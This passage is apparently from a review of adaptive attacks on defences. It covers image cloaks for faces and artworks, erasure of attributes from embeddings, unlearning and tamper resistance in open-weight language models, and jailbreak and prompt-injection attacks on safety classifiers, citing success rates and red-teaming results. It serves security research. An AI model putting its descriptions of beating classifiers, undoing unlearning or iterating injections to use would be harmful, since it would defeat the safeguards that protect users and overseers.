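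The 6% in the table is the clearest evidence that updates can't repair old pictures. Fawkes 1.0 completely defeated Celeb1M, the network it targeted, when all of a person's pictures carried the new cloak, but when half still carried the old one, Celeb1M recognised the person almost every time.

### Secret cloaks and old pictures

A cloak could depend on a random secret that differs for each user. The attacker could still run the tool with many other secrets and train on the results, as with the secret versions of AWA on Tor. Retraining would fail only if a model that learned to resist those cloaks still couldn't resist the user's own. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that existing tools lack this property and that building one with it is an open problem.

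They argue that waiting would defeat even a secret cloak. Hiding the cloak's details achieves nothing, because the attacker doesn't study the cloak but waits for a network that is less sensitive to whatever it changes. This is plausible for a cloak computed against today's networks, since whatever the secret, the perturbation would exploit weaknesses in those same networks. But it is a prediction about future networks, and they don't say when such a network would arrive. If a cloak had a 20% chance each year of meeting a network that defeats it, it would have an 11% chance of surviving ten years and a 33% chance of surviving five, and some users might find five years of protection worthwhile.

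Even a perfect cloak would do little for people who already have clean pictures online, because an attacker can choose to use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared. Evtimov and colleagues tried to solve this by having other people upload decoys, which are pictures altered so that their embeddings resemble the user's. A search for the user then returns the decoys' names. When the people making the decoys had access to the search network, two to four decoys per clean picture were enough. Without that access, using more decoys, and stronger ones, could still reduce identification by Microsoft's Azure face service to under 10%. An attacker who ignores recent pictures would also ignore the decoys, but would miss people who joined social media later.

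Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also claim that cloaking reduces some people's privacy, because they post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. That claim depends on how users behave, which the experiments didn't measure. Ben Zhao, one of the designers of Fawkes, told UChicago CS News that he expected short-term countermeasures but also expected such tools to have a lasting role.

### Glaze and the artists who use it

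Zhao's group also makes Glaze, which protects artists from style mimicry, where someone trains an image generator on an artist's work to produce new pictures in the same style. Glaze alters an artwork so that the generator's image encoder, which converts pictures to numbers, misreads its style. The encoder might treat a realistic charcoal portrait as something like an abstract painting. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage the generator by teaching it false associations between images and concepts. People have downloaded the two tools over 8.8 million times, according to the project page for LightShed, a later attack on both.

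*Glaze* (2023) reports that over 93% of the artists its developers surveyed judged the protection effective. IMPRESS, a 2023 attack, was claimed to remove this protection, but Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran its code and found several limitations, described in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, more carefully in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and, for each artist, trained a generator on 18 protected pictures. For each of ten prompts, five people compared the result with a picture from a generator trained on unprotected art. An attack's success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the picture from the generator trained on protected art, so 50% means the protection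 made no visible difference.

Glaze performed poorly even before the researchers tried to get around it. People preferred the imitation made from protected art about 30% of the time, while Glaze's own evaluation implied 10% at most. The researchers attribute the difference to small changes in the training software and settings, which an artist can't control. After the researchers processed the pictures with ordinary image tools, the median success rate of the best method exceeded 40% against all three protections. This rate was about the same for contemporary artists as for historical ones, which answers one of the objections to IMPRESS.

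Choosing the best of four attack methods for each prompt produced imitations at least as good as those made from unprotected art. This comparison favours the attack, because it had four attempts at each prompt while the generator trained on unprotected art had one. The judges were online workers, since most of the artists the researchers contacted were reluctant to take part. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary buyers' opinions matter too, because an artist could lose them as customers.

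### Updates and the makers' reply

Glaze 2.0 came out after the study, and Hönig and colleagues found that it didn't stop their attacks either. In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the attacks had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0, but said that the processing often damaged faces and textured art. The team had first tested its own version of the attack, but the researchers' code produced better pictures. The team then released version 2.1, which it says protects better, although the results still vary between styles.

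The Glaze team's main objection is that imperfect tools can still be useful, as virus scanners and spam filters are, and that artists will apply the new version to their old work. The comparison holds for new artworks but not for old ones. An updated spam filter protects against future email, whereas a new version of Glaze can't change copies that someone has already saved. Replacing a picture on the artist's website helps only against people who haven't yet downloaded it and can't find it in an archive. On the Glaze website, the team warns that future methods may expose previously protected art and calls the tool a first step while legal and regulatory efforts continue.

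The two sides disagree more about what artists do with the technology than about the technology itself. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists may publish work they would otherwise have held back, while the Glaze team says most artists understand the risk, but neither group offers data.

### LightShed and the results of 2026

The Glaze team keeps its code private to make adaptive attacks harder, and says that Glaze's changes differ for each artwork. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, needed only the tools' output, which they used to train a network to recognise and remove the perturbations, much as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with faces. The network detected 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade, with no false alarms on clean ones. They report that the attack also works against Glaze, and that a single model can recognise several kinds of protection.

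LightShed did badly in a later test on pictures protected by Mist, reported in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026). In more than 85% of comparisons, people preferred images from a generator trained on clean pictures to those from a generator trained on LightShed's output. General-purpose image models given no information about Mist did better. The study had only 21 participants and used pictures of cats. It found no significant difference in quality between images made from clean pictures and from Mist-protected ones, so Mist may have offered little protection for either attack to remove.

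Another of their experiments compares retraining with waiting for a newer model. UnGANable protects photographs of faces against manipulation, and the researchers measured how often an attacker could recover the person's identity. An older image model succeeded in 63.7% of cases, which rose to 69.7% after training on protected pictures. A newer model with no such training reached 77.8%, so for this tool, a better model helped the attacker more than training on protected pictures did.

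Pleimling and colleagues also let the defender prepare for their attack by including an image model when computing the perturbation. On 17 photographs whose earlier protection the attack had defeated, the new protection worked only about one time in six.

Some artworks stay protected even after strong processing to remove the perturbation. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected*, applied six protection methods, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks. They counted an artwork as protected if at least about half of the generated images had lost its style or were too distorted to use. This standard is lenient, since an imitator can generate several images and keep the best. After the processing, the best single method at full strength protected between 47% and 55% of artworks, depending on the measure.

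Kang and colleagues also address the problem, raised by Hönig and colleagues, that artists can't check how well their own work is protected. Their program makes a short trial perturbation and predicts whether any available protection method will be strong enough. On one measure of style, 74% of the artworks it approved survived the strong processing, compared with 33% of those it warned about. An artist could use the warning to keep a vulnerable picture offline. But the program learns from existing attacks, so its approval can't account for attacks invented after the picture is published.

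## Information removed from neural networks

Some defences try to remove information that a neural network already holds, or to keep the network from learning it. The information may be a private attribute, such as the gender of a text's author, or hazardous knowledge in a language model. Designers usually show that a particular classifier or set of questions no longer extracts the information, but an attacker can keep training until another method extracts it.

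### Training an encoder against a companion classifier

A text classifier usually has an encoder, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a final part that uses the vector for a task such as judging sentiment. The vector often reveals things about the author that the task doesn't need. Adversarial removal tries to prevent this by training a companion classifier alongside the encoder. The companion learns to predict the private attribute z from the vector, while the encoder learns to do its task and make the companion fail. If h is the encoder, c the task classifier, a the companion and y the correct answer to the task, the encoder tries to minimise

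L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(a(h(x)), z)

where L measures error and λ sets how much the encoder gains from misleading the companion.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this defence on tweets. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to judge sentiment or detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, alongside an adversary that tried to predict a private attribute from the encoder's vectors. The private attributes were the writer's race (inferred from location and wording), gender and age group. Each attribute had two equally common groups, so guessing would score 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same design as the adversary and the same tweets. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy.

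| Task | Private attribute | Without removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Removal eliminated only 16% to 59% of the new classifier's advantage over guessing, even though the companion's accuracy was within about 4 points of 50% in every case, suggesting that the attribute was gone or nearly so. For race in the sentiment task, accuracy rose to 59.7% on tweets not used to train the encoder.

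One likely reason is that the companion has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing. Suppose the encoder gives every tweet from group A the value 1 and every tweet from group B the value −1. If an update to the encoder swaps the signs after the companion has learned this rule, the companion is wrong every time until it learns the new one. Its accuracy may average 50% even though the value always identifies the group. A new classifier trained after the encoder stops changing can be right every time.

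The companion is also only one classifier, but the leak depends on the best classifier anyone could train. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger companions, a higher λ and several companions at once. Five companions lowered the new classifier's accuracy in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its task. They recommend always checking with a separately trained attacker. They also note that another 2018 paper on private text representations had reported only the companion's accuracy.

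### Linear erasure

A linear classifier adds up the numbers in a vector, each multiplied by a weight, and compares the total with a threshold. Restricting the attacker to linear classifiers makes it possible to remove an attribute by calculation. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, which works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
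2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses, so that all vectors have the same value along it.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the altered vectors and repeat until none does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues used a method that retrains a linear attacker at every step. They applied it for 35 rounds to vectors that represent English words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating words with male associations from words with female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the altered vectors still reached 85.0%.

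The 35 rounds were mostly unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports similar protection against linear classifiers from a single projection, which removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are exactly what such protection requires. If X is the vector and Z the attribute, the condition is

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every group i

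This is the same as requiring every number in the vector to have zero covariance with the attribute.

To see why the condition works, take any linear predictor b + WX and any convex loss L, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. Then

E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)]

The inequality holds because the average of a convex loss is never lower than the loss at the average. The equality holds because all groups have the same average vector. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that gives the same answer for everyone, so no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

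LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that is correlated with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling. When its designers removed gender from vectors representing short biographies, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

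Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose members of group A have the value −1 or 1, equally often, and members of group B always have 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives everyone the same score. But the nonlinear rule "A if the value isn't 0" is always right. Even the linear rule "A if the value is above 0.5" is right 75% of the time when the groups are equally large. Equal averages guarantee only that a linear model can't beat a constant score on a convex loss, and accuracy isn't a convex loss.

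The LEACE paper conjectures that a defender cannot stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the vectors, unless the defender knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form, where a defender could not find it.

### LEACE against new attackers

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much a nonlinear attacker recovers in practice. They applied LEACE to the vectors that four image networks produce for celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the permitted task and the other was to be hidden. They scored each attacker by how often it ranked a random picture with the hidden attribute above a random picture without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

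A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5 every time. LEACE guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence about the attackers a defender should worry about. On new pictures, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image network, because averages that match in one sample don't match perfectly in another. Small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

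He and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where hospitals might share vectors instead of images. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the hidden attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. After LEACE, the vectors still revealed more about the tube than the diagnosis did. Among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis alone is no help, an attacker using the vectors scored 0.771 at guessing who had a tube. The attacker's score across all patients, 0.804, does not show this leak because it is below the 0.886 that someone could score from the diagnosis alone, since many patients with a collapsed lung have a tube.

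| Score | Original vectors | LEACE | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker finding tubes, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear user detecting a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural-network user detecting a collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The last column is their own variant of LEACE, which equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. It leaks about as much as LEACE but preserves much more of the permitted information. LEACE's main drawback here is visible in the second row, where it badly hurt honest users with linear models, while a neural network could still find both the diagnosis and the tube.

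### Unlearning and the relearning test

An attacker who has only the vectors must train a separate classifier, but one who has the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can continue training the network itself. This is possible with any open-weight language model, because the developer publishes the weights. A company that hosts its own model can also put classifiers around it, but no developer can monitor or repair downloaded copies.

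Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. One common approach pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards random noise, while leaving its vectors for harmless text alone. Researchers test the result by relearning, in which they fine-tune the model (train it further) on a comparatively small amount of text and measure whether the knowledge returns. They usually measure this with the WMDP benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge and don't contain it. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25% on average.

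A higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the model never lost the knowledge, or that the attacker has just taught it. If the knowledge returns much faster than a model could learn it from nothing, it was probably still in the network. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually leaves a capability intact under a thin "wrapper" that further fine-tuning easily removes.

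Tamper-resistant training is meant to slow relearning. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) proposed TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which first applies unlearning, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that the safeguard is harder to undo. They tested TAR against 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning, and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps (updates of the weights). RepNoise, from 2024, uses only the noise approach. In its reported tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

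### How fine-tuning settings changed the result

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in 2024, re-tested both defences using the models their designers had published. For RepNoise, they also kept the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the fine-tuning examples, which the original test had always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times, with a different random order each time. At two learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights) from the original evaluation, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as one that had never had the defence. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result.

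TAR also failed when Qi and colleagues repeated some of its designers' own attacks with different random seeds. These attacks used 1,000 steps, far fewer than the 5,000 TAR was supposed to withstand. They found that results could also change greatly with a different implementation of the same fine-tuning, slightly different settings, or a small change in how the test questions were worded.

Repeating an attack matters because an attacker can keep the best result. If one run had a 30% chance of breaking a defence, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of breaking it at least once. The average result could look reassuring even though an attacker with five runs would probably break the defence.

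A claim that a model "resists 5,000 steps" therefore needs several more details. The number of steps and the size of each batch determine how much text the attacker uses, and the learning rate determines how much each batch can change the model. RepNoise's designers acknowledged that high learning rates could break it. The kind of text matters too, as does the attacker's freedom to try many combinations. If C(a) is the cost of a fine-tuning attack a, and the attacker can spend at most B, the quantity to report is

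S(B) = max over attacks a with C(a) ≤ B of the score after attack a

As on Tor, the best attack that researchers have tried gives only a lower bound on this figure.

The strongest attack is especially hard to find when the attacker is trying to recover information removed from a neural network. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker who edits the weights often has about 1,000 times as many numbers to adjust as one who edits only the input. The attacker also has more settings to get wrong, so an attack may fail only because it was badly tuned. They add that no open-weight model can be impossible to fine-tune. A defender can only hope to make the useful changes difficult.

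Qi and colleagues suggest that designers limit their claims, as safe makers do. One common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

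1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist and approved those with fewer than two. This cleared over 90% of documents cheaply.
2. A small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, judged the rest and rejected those it rated as too close to the hazardous topics.

The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% to 9% of the total. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The models trained on filtered data scored low on the hazardous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

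They then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the best existing safeguards applied after training, including circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps. The difference supports the view that unlearning mostly hides knowledge.

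The attack was larger than those in most earlier tests but used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. An attacker with more text or computing power could recover more of the removed information, and there is no proven limit on how much, unlike with fixed-rate traffic on Tor. The models were also small and, by design, not competitive with the best of their size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it had kept.

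Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant text.

### Wider tests of open-weight models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) standardises the search over attack settings. It tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and tries many fine-tuning settings for each combination of model and attack instead of one that the designer chose. It also measures whether the model remains useful, since an attacker gains little from a model that complies but can no longer answer well. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model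 on prompts written to get round its refusals. Defences added after the main training largely failed. This doesn't contradict the findings on filtered data, because filtering happens earlier.

Developers may not run such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do after someone removed the safeguards. Without that test, a developer does not know what an attacker could get from the model.

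*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can often manipulate its prompts or internal vectors instead of fine-tuning it, which takes far fewer resources and leaves the weights unchanged. The paper tests three models this way, including one whose developers built safety into its pretraining. A defence that makes relearning very slow could still fail against such an attacker, who doesn't need the model to relearn anything if the knowledge is still there.

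## Safety classifiers and monitors in AI systems

A company that keeps its model's weights private stops outsiders from fine-tuning it, but its customers can still send it any text they like. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model answers it when it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. Companies train their models to resist both attacks. Some also run safety classifiers, which are separate models that read the prompt, the answer or both, and block whatever they rate as harmful.

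### Who trains and who searches

Here the defence is the learned model, and the attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong. The table compares this with padding on Tor.

| | Tor padding | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's first move | Publishes the padding software | Trains the classifier and switches it on |
| Attacker's response | Trains a model on padded traffic | Searches for text that the classifier misses |
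| Attacker's information | Labelled traces from their own client | The service's answers and refusals |
| What the defender sees | Nothing, because the attacker only listens | Every attempt on the service |
| Defender's later moves | Changes the padding for future visits | Retrains the classifier, bans accounts |
| Usual measure of success | Average accuracy | One harmful answer, or one method that works on most questions |

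The defender commits to a defence first, whether the attacker is static or adaptive. A static attacker now means someone who reuses attacks that worked on earlier systems. An adaptive attacker tries attacks on the new defence, sees which ones fail and changes them. Training a model to write the attacks can help, but it isn't essential.

Let s(a) be the probability that the text a gets a harmful answer past the defence. A test on a fixed list of old attacks gives the average of s(a) over that list, while an adaptive attacker is looking for

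max over all texts a of s(a)

The strongest attacker against a Tor defence is the best possible classifier, and ordinary training is a fairly reliable way to approach it. An attacker facing a safety classifier has to search for text that gets past it, which is harder. A program can follow the gradient to change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but in text it has to replace whole words. Rando and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that people still found better attacks than automated methods did. Researchers also can't limit the search as they do with images, where they usually allow only a small change to each pixel. A failed attack on a safety classifier is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on a Tor defence.

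It isn't always clear whether an attack succeeded. A website label is right or wrong, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues warn that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that blocked answers using the same judge that scored the test would get a perfect score, even if it let harmful answers through.

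### When one success is enough

Average accuracy can be the wrong measure for a safeguard. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier lets through 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A jailbreaker can at least see which attempt produced an answer, whereas an eavesdropper on Tor who is right once in a thousand guesses learns almost nothing, because they can't tell which guess was right.

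Real attempts aren't independent. If 0.1% means the classifier misses one topic in a thousand, an attacker interested in another topic will fail however many times they repeat the request. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts.

The formula also ignores the defender, who can see the attempts. Suppose the company bans the attacker's account after a failed attempt with probability b. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

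p / [p + (1 − p) · b]

With p at 0.1% and b at 1%, this is about 9%. But opening ten accounts brings it back up to 61%, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Bans are no use against attackers who practise on their own copy of a classifier, which they can do if its developer has published the weights.

### Twelve published defences

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose for each defence whichever of four methods seemed most likely to work:

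- A gradient method uses the model's weights to work out which words to change.
- A search program keeps a pool of attacks, has a language model rewrite the most promising ones and discards the rest.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and receives a score for each. Training then adjusts its weights so that it writes more attacks like the high-scoring ones.
- Over 500 people competed online to beat the defences by hand.

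Reinforcement learning comes closest to retraining on Tor, but the attacker's model learns from scores instead of labelled examples.

| Approach | Defence | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
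| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2% on the same benchmark. Models trained on known attacks learned to resist those attacks but not new ones, as had happened years earlier with image classifiers.

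Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on something that the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same actions, which would suggest that the text it read contains instructions. An attack that took no account of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points.

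The percentages aren't a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the tasks its designers had used. They also set no limit on the attackers' computing power, and let the search program see the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. They wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how many resources an attack would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day doesn't offer real security.

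People did better than the programs. On a selection of cases that both had tried, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. This compares hundreds of people with one program, but it shows that an automated test alone would have missed weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues, who published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, still consider detectors a useful layer against unsophisticated attackers.

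### What an attacker learns in 15 rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how much an attacker gains from seeing earlier attempts fail. Its benchmark has 21 tasks in which a model has to do a job, such as rating a vendor or replying to customers, while the attacker controls part of the text the model reads. The attacker wins if the model does something specific that the task forbids, such as revealing a protected code.

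Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing fought five battles per task, 945 in all, and each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could see its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defending model started afresh every time.

| Defender | Attacker won in round 1 | Attacker won within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
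| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(These figures come from the full paper. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract has 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.) The attacker's success rate was still rising when the battles ended, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. On three tasks where attackers had 15 tries, an attacker that could see its history won 13 of 36 battles, while one without that access won none. The formula for independent attempts would give both the same chance of winning.

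Jain and colleagues also saved 62 winning sequences of attacks and replayed them in new sessions. The sequences worked again 67% of the time against the model they had beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other two. Testing a new model on attacks collected from an old one could therefore make the new model look much safer than it is.

Averages hid large differences between tasks. In a larger test of keeping a secret, Opus 4.6 gave it away in 30 of 60 battles, while Gemini gave it away in 3. In a test of resisting false claims of authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none. A simple defence was also uneven in its effects. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to prefer its original task to later text that contradicted it, and the attacker's success rate over six tasks fell from 41% to 26%. The rate fell to zero on two tasks, but on the secret-keeping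 task the attacker won 18 times out of 45 both with and without the paragraph. A real attacker could choose the tasks on which the paragraph made no difference.

Letting the defending model see earlier rounds helped more, reducing the attacker's success on three tasks from 57.4% to 31.5%. This supports monitoring a customer's requests over time instead of judging each one alone, although an attacker who can open a new account can start again with no history.

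These results probably understate what a determined person could do, because the attacking models sometimes refused to write attacks and the defending models had no real tools to misuse.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Some developers test their safeguards on paid human attackers, known as red-teamers. Anthropic did this with classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them in four steps:

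1. They wrote a constitution, a list of rules for permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs translated and rephrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreaks and generated new attacks.
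4. The researchers fine-tuned two language models on the results. One reads prompts. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and stops it if the predicted harm passes a threshold.

The third step is data augmentation, as on Tor, but here the defender uses it to recognise many versions of the same attack.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions,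 and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

The system that passed this test refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. An improved version, trained on different rules about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the red-teamers had not tried to break it, so the evidence that it protects against attacks is weaker than for the first system.

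The red-teaming also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One report's apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is of little use to a novice whose project has many steps. If a project needs ten detailed answers and each has an independent 60% chance of getting through, all ten get through only 0.6% of the time. But an attacker can retry the questions that failed, and after enough attempts the chance for each question may be far above 60%.

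### A cheaper system and its test

Anthropic next tested a version of the same design with a much lower refusal rate, and it was less secure than the 2025 results had suggested. After an average of 27 hours, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question with at least half the normal detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to one classifier checking only the prompt and the other only the answer.

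They replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they added a first classifier that needs less compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a linear classifier that reads the internal vectors the main model already computes. It needs almost no extra compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model. For those conversations, the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

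| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. It took 30 hours to find the one high-risk flaw, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

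The production version uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk flaws. Even if attempts were independent, chance would give one or none about 12% of the time. The production version's lead over the two systems in the middle of the table amounts to less than one expected flaw. The questions, the payments and the model behind the classifiers also changed between some of the tests.

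Results for the two-stage system depended heavily on who tested it. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the programme found some, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The VoicePrivacy organisers saw a similar result when they invited new teams to attack systems that had passed the standard test.

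A successful jailbreak may also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had troubled the older design. The model normally answered 74% correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The researchers take the difference between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

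### Retraining after an attack

The defender on a hosted service can retrain as well. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a classifier can learn from very few successful attacks. They used six jailbreaking strategies and three language models, each with a classifier that checks prompts. The best of their methods works like this:

1. The company finds at least one successful attack of each type, perhaps through a review that is too slow to run while customers wait.
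2. A language model makes up to 1,000 attempts to write similar attacks with other harmful requests.
3. The company fine-tunes the classifier on these attacks and on harmless prompts, then adjusts its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

With one example of each strategy, this reduced the success of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and of variants the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Most of the reduction came from generating extra attacks. Average success across both groups was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full number.

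The test reverses the usual mistake, because the defender was retrained but the attackers were not. The variants came from a fixed test set, so nobody adjusted an attack after seeing how the new classifier responded. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it. In the ICML benchmark, an attacker that had won no battles won more than a third of them once it could learn from its failures. A fair test of rapid retraining would let both sides adapt over several rounds.

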